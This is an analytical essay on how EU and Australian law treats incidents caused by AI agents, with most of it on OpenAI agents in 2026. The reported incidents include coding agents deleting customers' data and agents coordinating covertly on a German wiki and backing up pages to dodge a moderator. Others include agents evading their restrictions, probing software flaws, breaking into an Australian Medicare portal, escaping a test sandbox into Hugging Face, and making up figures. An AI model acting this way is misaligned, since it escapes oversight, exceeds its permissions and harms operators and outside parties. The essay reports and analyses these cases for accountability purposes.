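A coding agent that updates a power grid's control software has no protective purpose, so it could be a safety component only if its failure would endanger people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the consequence-based route. The Omnibus excludes systems that serve only efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so an agent that could black out a city might qualify. The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, since it describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety.

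Even if the agent does qualify, a city-wide blackout that destroys equipment would not have to be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act as the Commission's draft interprets it. The Act limits its own reporting duty where equivalent duties exist, to avoid duplicate reports, and grid operators already have to report significant incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The draft concludes that for AI in critical infrastructure, only infringements of fundamental rights remain reportable under the AI Act. Its example is a system that cuts power to low-income areas whenever supplies run short.

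Requiring only one report makes some sense, because engineers restoring power should not have to fill in two forms. But NIS2 requires the grid operator, who may know little about the agent, to report to cybersecurity authorities. AI supervisors could miss that the same agent is running in ten other countries.

The Commission may also have interpreted the exception too broadly. Article 73(9) applies it to providers who themselves have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A grid operator that built its own AI would qualify, but a software company that sells a coding agent to the operator may have no such duty. On the stricter reading, a company without one would have to report the blackout within two days.

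### Incidents with several causes

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance assumes accidents involve one system, one event and a simple link between cause and harm. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responded to each other so quickly that shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The paper calls for the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between systems, and that harm can build up over many small events.

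The test in the Commission's draft can be met even when a loss has several causes. At PocketOS, the data would have survived if the agent had not sent the request, if Railway had asked for confirmation, or if Railway had kept the backups elsewhere. The agent still caused the loss under the test, because the loss would not have happened without its action. Two AI agents that each contributed a necessary step would both meet the test.

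The fuel prices are a much harder case. Each algorithm responded to competitors' prices, as its owner intended, so it is difficult to find a malfunction in any of them. The causal test is also hard to apply if several systems contribute to the same harm and it would have occurred even if any one of them had been absent. The critics are right that the draft does not resolve this.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft offers no way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report an incident. This matters for coding agents because the customer made the incident public in both cases above. However, they overstate the guidelines' legal force when they write that the guidelines would become legally binding in August 2026. The obligation comes from Article 73, and the guidelines only set out how the Commission interprets it.

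The Commission has not published final guidance and has not visibly changed anything in response. According to Mondaq, its draft guidelines on classification treat connected agents as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This stops a provider from splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking parts, but it does not change what anyone must report. It also would not cover the fuel algorithms, which belong to competitors and serve no listed purpose.

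### The customer's remedies

A business that loses its data to a coding agent will therefore usually have to rely on private law, starting with its contract. Software suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for lost data and cap their liability, often at the fees the customer recently paid. Under such a cap, Lemkin could have recovered little more than his $600, however valuable the records were. PocketOS was in a worse position because its customers could hold it to its promises about the booking software while its own suppliers relied on their caps.

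People who have no contract with the supplier, such as the rental businesses, can sue in negligence. They would have to prove that the supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Supplying an agent that can delete live data without confirmation is decent evidence of carelessness. But courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, such as those from a day without bookings. A court may also reduce the damages of a customer who gave an agent access to live data or kept no independent backup. Insurance may not cover these losses either. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that the insurers Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley want to exclude some AI-related liabilities from their policies.

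The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) seems well suited to these cases. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability, and it applies whether or not the product is high-risk.

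The directive also recognises the destruction or corruption of data as damage, unlike its 1985 predecessor. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, and only natural persons can claim compensation. Both limits exclude SaaStr's records on executives and PocketOS's reservations.

The exclusion is stricter for data than for physical things. A laptop used for both work and leisure is covered, because the directive excludes property only if its use is exclusively professional. For data, the preamble rules out compensation even if the professional use is only partial, so a freelance translator could not claim for losing an address book that lists both friends and clients. A loss also does not automatically count if the owner can retrieve the data at no cost, as Lemkin did.

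Those who could claim are therefore mainly private users. A few days after Lemkin's posts, Vanlightly came across the case of Anurag Gupta, who was trying out Google's coding agent Gemini CLI when it deleted his files. If an agent marketed after 9 December 2026 deleted someone's only copies of family photographs, the owner could claim for any resulting financial loss, such as a specialist's fee for recovering them.

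## OpenAI agents on a German wiki

In May 2026, agents from inside OpenAI started writing on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Unlike SaaStr and PocketOS, the wiki's maintainers had not chosen to use a coding agent. The wiki was about 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. By early July the agents had edited it about 17,000 times.

Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the edits while searching the internet for stray AI agents. They published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Reuters ran the story the same day, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

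### What the agents were doing

The agents had to look up facts online under time limits. Each received a series of questions, usually five, and many were about American statistics such as smoking rates. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for its first question, then a long break, and then about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that could see those answers had a large advantage.

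OpenAI meant the agents only to read the internet, but they found a way to post on it. From 24 May they left lists of useful links on DseWiki. From 16 June they wrote to each other directly, asking for answers, pooling data and exchanging tips on getting round their restrictions. They used more than 3,700 names, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a human moderator had begun deleting the pages on 2 June. The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, and agents made backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ.

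OpenAI, which both developed and operated the agents, did not intend any of this, and there is no sign that an attacker instructed them. It was therefore rogue behaviour in the strict sense. The researchers could read only what the agents posted, while OpenAI holds the records of the agents' reasoning, so outsiders know much less about why the agents did it.

The researchers infer that the agents were not a product that customers were using. They base this on the scale of the activity and on the fact that 98.5% of the DseWiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

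### Counting the edits

The published totals differ mainly because they cover different things. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, and about 17,000 of those were edits to DseWiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, which is compatible with the researchers' number. The 17,000 figure is approximate because the wiki's records reliably keep only edits longer than 64 characters, and a few deleted pages are permanently lost.

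About 13,000 of the edits came in the week after 16 June. Regular editing of DseWiki lasted from 24 May to 22 June, with a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. The "two months" in several headlines fits only if the period starts with the agents' first attempts on another wiki, on 11 May.

Other sites came to light within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where they made close to 30 edits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own records and found edits, almost all on test pages, and failed attempts to compromise a public note-taking tool (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). It also found millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. It found no evidence that the agents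 had compromised its systems or data.

### When OpenAI knew

Internet addresses registered to OpenAI first visited DseWiki on 21 June, and the agents' regular editing stopped the next day. On 26 June, 33 addresses that the researchers link to OpenAI staff visited. The researchers conclude that employees had discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

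According to a Reuters report quoted by Willison, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it quiet while dealing with the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four people also said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the wiki.

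OpenAI had earlier occasions to mention the wiki. Its final report on Hugging Face, published on 26 August, does not explicitly mention it. On 10 August, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar had asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or testing. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not answered the question, although a footnote in its reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities".

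OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported (The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). This reason for not telling the public does not settle whether OpenAI had to tell a regulator.

### Article 55 and the Code's deadlines

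Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must track and document serious incidents. They must report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses corrective measures or supplies incomplete information.

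The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows, which the Act leaves open. The time runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the incident led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
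| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The two-day and 15-day limits come from the Code, not from Article 55 as Nolan says, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code only has to report without undue delay. A signatory that misses a deadline has broken a voluntary commitment. The Commission could treat that as evidence of undue delay, but it would still have to show that the Act required a report.

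Under the Code, the provider must report the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe its response, recommend any steps the authorities should take, and analyse the root cause, including safeguards that failed. Reports include near misses only as supporting data, if they seem connected to a serious incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with these models, with guidance on what to include.

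### A definition written for systems

Article 55 binds providers of AI *models*, but it relies on Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident, which involves an AI *system*. On a literal reading, a company that makes only a model has no system of its own that could malfunction.

Under that reading, providers would have almost nothing to report. The Act's preamble supports a broader one, under which a model's provider should report if the development or use of the model causes a serious incident. The Code similarly bases reporting on whether the provider's model was involved.

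The mismatch still matters in practice, for example when a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This is about the worst security failure a developer can have, but it involves no system malfunction and need not cause any of the four harms in the definition. The Code covers such a theft as a cybersecurity breach, a category with no counterpart in Article 3(49).

The gap between model and system is less of a problem than usual in the wiki case, because OpenAI built both. The wiki case and the Hugging Face breach both raise the separate question of whether Article 55 covers a model that its developer has not released. According to The Next Web, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed that question for the wiki.

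### Whether OpenAI owed a report

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, according to Nolan and The Next Web. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said which obligation OpenAI filed it under.

The argument that OpenAI had no duty to report starts from the four harms. Nobody died or fell ill, and a hobby wiki is not critical infrastructure. The researchers removed personal information from the data they published, so a breach of data protection rules is conceivable, but nobody has shown one. That leaves serious harm to property. Anyone could edit the site, hardly anyone used it, and a moderator could delete the unwanted pages. Nobody has shown that DseWiki could no longer serve its intended purpose, so the damage would not meet the test in the Commission's draft guidance. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It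 May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the filing, and in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* he places the wiki below the Act's standard. His company sells training on AI compliance, but the text of the definition supports him.

The agents arguably damaged the site, but their effects there and elsewhere, even taken together, look more like a nuisance than serious harm. During the busiest week they made almost 1,900 edits a day, far more than one moderator could clear by hand, and some of the pages they touched are gone. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, written by an AI model, also refers to harm to property (OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026)). The definition does not say where one incident ends and another begins, so the incident could be taken to include everything the agents did on every site they reached,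 including their possible part in the Wikimedia outage. That would strengthen the case for serious harm, but the cause of the outage is uncertain.

A second reply is that the incident falls under the Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches. Writing on a wiki that anyone can edit is hardly a break-in, but the agents also defeated OpenAI's own restrictions, tried to exploit weaknesses in the wiki's software and posed as its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said that this "crossed a line" and amounted to hacking, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected*. OpenAI disagrees. The Code also covers only serious breaches, and nobody has reported that the agents stole data or took control of the server. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within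 weeks*, concludes that the episode doesn't fit cleanly into the Code's categories for breaches or serious harm.

Under the Act's definition, the argument against a duty to report is stronger. The question is closer under the Code, because the agents' attempted attacks on the software went well beyond unwanted posting. A company in doubt also has good reason to file, because filing takes little effort and is not an admission of infringement, while wrongly deciding not to file could lead to a fine.

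If OpenAI was required to report, its report was probably late. The five-day limit would have expired on 26 June and the 15-day limit on 6 July if OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement on 21 June, when its addresses first visited the wiki. The Commission confirmed 78 days after that first visit that it had received the report but would not say when, so OpenAI may have filed it earlier.

The Next Web also concludes that a reporting system fails if it depends on the provider noticing first and the provider does not notice. That is a real weakness, but the visits in June suggest that OpenAI did know in this case. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell anyone.

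### What the Commission did

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. He said the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI.

Outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. The accounts of a filing are more convincing because a named spokesman confirmed it, but neither side has published the document. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI took the narrow view of its duty that the Act's wording allows.

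Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, said that the AI Act already gives the Commission the powers it needs against risky agents, but that the AI Office lacks staff and resources (Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората*).

In October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had asked for the answers in late August, before the wiki became public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

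Euronews reported on 14 October 2026 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission has not announced any finding or fine over the wiki.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download Ruby code packages. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) date the agents' activity there from 5 May to 18 June, so it began before the activity on DseWiki. Independent researchers made the RubyGems activity public on 11 September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

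The effects on RubyGems were easier to see than those on the wiki. On 12 May Ruby Central, which runs the registry, stopped accepting new registrations for four days. It also deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. In a statement published by Euractiv, it said much the same and added that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws.

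A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. OpenAI therefore appears to have reported the incident with no demonstrated damage but not the RubyGems incident, which coincided with a four-day suspension.

The explanation may depend on which facts OpenAI accepts. If its agents uploaded the malicious files, the episode looks like a cyberattack, and the Code's five-day reporting limit would probably apply. If they only used the registry to reach the internet, someone else may have caused the suspension, and OpenAI would have no listed harm to report.

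The reporting deadline also depends on when OpenAI discovered the episode. If it learned of it only from the researchers on 11 September, the five-day limit had passed by the time of Euractiv's article but the 15-day limit had not, so the lack of a report on 18 September doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code. The company said it was still investigating its agents' behaviour during training, and no later filing or Commission decision on RubyGems has become public.

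### OpenAI's own rules for disclosure

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment and promised a framework within weeks. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected behaviour.

The framework is voluntary and concerns disclosure to the public. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then consider what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

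- Cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, with no fixed date.

An event can therefore qualify without causing damage, which makes the framework much broader than Article 3(49), as the six published cases show. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, one model used other people's exposed access keys without authorisation to look for earnings figures, and made the figures up when it failed to get them. Another uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. In a third case, models used a software repository as a message board. Few, if any, of these events would count as serious incidents under the AI Act.

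The framework sets no clear threshold for when OpenAI must publish. OpenAI's staff decide case by case, and the company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025 and became public about eleven months later. The delay would be much shorter under the new targets, if OpenAI keeps to them.

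They would do less for the incidents that prompted the framework. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone into the track for large investigations, which is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)). The wiki and RubyGems incidents also involved third parties, so they would probably have gone there too, and OpenAI would have had no deadline for any of the three. The Code, by contrast, sets short deadlines for some of the gravest incidents, which is workable because the provider can send a first report and complete it later, and OpenAI could have done the same.

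Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that legislators should expand the existing laws. In late November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

None of these arrangements does much for the owners of the affected websites. Article 55 and the Code direct reports to public authorities, and neither requires a provider to tell site owners that its agents have used their sites. OpenAI's framework mentions notifying third parties only as a possible part of a larger investigation. The Wikimedia Foundation had to search its own records to find out what the agents had done, and complained of the effort it took to trace the activity to OpenAI. DseWiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages for almost three weeks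 before anyone at OpenAI is known to have looked at the site.

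## The break-in at an Australian government website

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), three days before the first visit to DseWiki from the company's internet addresses. The agent was researching public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then got past the restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

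OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and nobody has suggested that an attacker directed them, so the break-in was rogue behaviour in the strict sense.

### What the agent was and what it reached

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, and it lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent was therefore not a product in use. This is OpenAI's own account, but no evidence has emerged that a customer was involved.

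The portal holds aggregate statistics on Medicare and pharmaceuticals, and separate systems hold individual claims and payments, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

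It is less clear what happened on other government systems. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three agencies whose systems the agent may have affected: the Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. OpenAI later reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). But an agent can "access" a site just by reading a public page, so it may not have broken into all six. The Medicare portal is the only one where OpenAI and the government have both described access to non-public files.

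### Eighty-three days

OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, TechRadar reports, during the review of its agents' past activity that followed the Hugging Face breach. It waited another 30 days before telling Australia, and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice arrived on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by Australian dates. (The 84 days in press reports come from pairing an American date with an Australian one.)

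OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman.

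The government was responsible for some of this delay, and its systems had failed to detect the intrusion throughout the Australian winter. Still, OpenAI's month of silence is hard to excuse. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the break-in for weeks.

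OpenAI apologised in late September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October before a parliamentary inquiry into AI. He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

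### Notices to other organisations

By 25 September OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Bots Access US Census Data, Company Alerts Dozens Of Organisations*. OpenAI sends a notice if its software may have bypassed a service's security controls, made the service less available or otherwise harmed it. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, and the company expected it to take months.

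OpenAI also disclosed that its models had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data. These cases were much milder than the Australian one. The models read public information, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had used SEC credentials, accessed accounts or changed data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). OpenAI added that a notice does not mean there was a security incident.

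The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of the number of break-ins, and it may leave out some attempts. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site. Transluce also found activity on other federal and state sites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

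### No AI statute and no clear duty to notify

Australia had no AI statute in June 2026. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* reports that the government promised mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI systems in 2024 but abandoned them in the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. It chose instead to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology, and to set up an AI Safety Institute. The institute is advisory and has no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The same article quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, who compared the approach to trying to "regulate drones with road rules" and singled out agents as the problem.

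The existing reporting laws do not appear to have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone that its agent had entered someone else's server, because they place the duty to report on the victim. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to give notice when someone gains access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. The agent reached no personal information, and Services Australia, not OpenAI, held the files. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of critical assets to report cyber incidents that affect those assets. The Cyber Security Act of 2024 requires businesses that pay a ransom to report the payment.

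If the portal had been in Portugal, the best argument for a duty to report the break-in would have come from the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That limit would have expired on 16 August. The argument would be stronger than in the wiki case because this agent did get into a server. But it is doubtful whether a breach with such small effects is serious, and whether the duty covers an unreleased model.

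### Hacking without a hacker

If a person had done what the agent did, police would have had an obvious suspect and an obvious offence. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code carries up to two years in prison. A prosecutor must prove three things:

- A person caused unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system.
- The person intended to cause that access or modification.
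- The person knew that it was unauthorised.

The first element is easier to prove than it looks. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards might be enough. OpenAI's staff were in America, but that doesn't matter because the result occurred in Australia.

The case fails on the other two. As far as anyone knows, whoever started the test wanted figures on medical spending. OpenAI learned of the access in August, long after it had ended, and learning of it then does not amount to having intended it in June. The agent's reasoning doesn't count either, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit an offence.

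The closest American offence has the same gap, because someone must have accessed the computer intentionally. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a "protected" computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information by doing so. Protected computers include almost any computer connected to the internet, and foreign ones if their use affects American commerce or communications. For the SEC and Census pages, a prosecutor would also fail to show that the access was unauthorised, because in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) a federal appeals court thought that reading a public website is probably not access "without authorization".

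#### Recklessness

A reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification. That sounds closer to what a developer does when it lets a poorly contained agent onto the internet. Both statutes mention recklessness only in offences about damage, where the prosecutor must still prove a knowing or intentional intrusion. Legislators would have to change the access offences for recklessness to be enough.

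Even then, the date of the break-in would make it difficult for a prosecutor to prove awareness of the risk. OpenAI staff apparently discovered the wiki activity a few days after the Medicare break-in, and the Hugging Face breach came to light in July. One of the cases that OpenAI published in September dates from October 2025, which would matter if its staff knew about it at the time. Awareness would be much easier to prove for a break-in that happened today.

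Under the Australian Code, people also intend a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A court would probably require awareness of something much closer to the actual intrusion than the general fact that some agents will break in somewhere. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and a company that runs unreliable agents that many times might be said to know this general fact. But if that were enough, a road builder who expects a certain number of fatal accidents would intend the deaths.

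#### Corporate fault and negligence

Australian law has an unusual rule that may suit this case better. A company can be at fault if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted an offence, and a prosecutor can prove this by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. No individual manager needs to have wanted the break-in. But the prosecutor would have to show that the culture tolerated unauthorised access, which is more than carelessness about containing agents. Courts have also had few chances to apply the rule. American federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, so a prosecutor there would still have to prove that an employee had the required intention.

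Negligence would describe the facts best, and the Australian Code lets a court infer a company's negligence from inadequate management, control or supervision. But negligence is not enough for the access offence.

A company can be liable in civil law for harm caused by its AI. According to a Mondaq note on the Hugging Face breach, the relevant questions include who had control, what safeguards existed and whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer quoted by Live Science, doubts that a company can escape responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own. She is probably right, but Services Australia would need to show a loss, and it has little to claim beyond the cost of investigating and repairing an old statistics portal. The American hacking statute also allows civil claims, but expressly excludes those for negligent software design.

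A court is unlikely to test any of this in the Medicare case. In September the government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources already thought it unlikely that it had, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report that cites Australia's ABC. In November the Australian Federal Police said that it had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government was itself the victim and evidently chose not to make a formal report. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court or prosecutor has published such a finding. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over several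 incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Australia's proposed law

The government had announced in July that it would legislate national AI standards. According to the campaign group GetUp, Parliament set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. The break-in therefore changed the content of Australia's plans to regulate AI more than the decision to regulate it.

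On 10 November the government announced that the standards would include binding safety and security duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, rapidly notify the government of incidents, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties.

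The first duty matters most here because it would apply during testing. A prosecutor can act only after a break-in and must then find a person who intended it, while a claimant must wait for a loss. A regulator with these powers could ask why a company is giving an agent with reduced safeguards access to the internet, and could penalise poor precautions even if the agent never accessed anyone else's server. The duties would also apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, so the government would not have to show that the model was on sale there.

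The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the incident. One is to consider changes to criminal law, including a suggested offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm when their model "engages in harmful conduct". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, but it applies only if a person connected with the company paid or offered the bribe. The suggested AI offence would not require a person to have done anything criminal, so it would close the gap over intention. It might still not cover the Medicare break-in, whose direct implications Albanese called "minor", unless unauthorised access itself counts as harm.

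According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report recommends that regulators not be allowed to base penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. This protection seems sensible, provided that it doesn't cover late reports, because a company that expects a fine for every honest report has a reason to spend longer validating an incident before reporting it.

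The committee made 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to the laboratories. None of them is law. The government has not said how it will define a frontier company or a reportable incident, or what it means by "rapidly". It plans to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the standards in parliament in 2027. The Home Affairs department has ordered government departments to check their systems by March for weaknesses that agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

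## The Hugging Face breach by unreleased models

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review that it began after a much larger break-in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models and data. An internal research model, which OpenAI says it never meant to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. The AI Act treats released and unreleased models very differently, so it may have applied to only one of them.

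### The breach and its discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates below.

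| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
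| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
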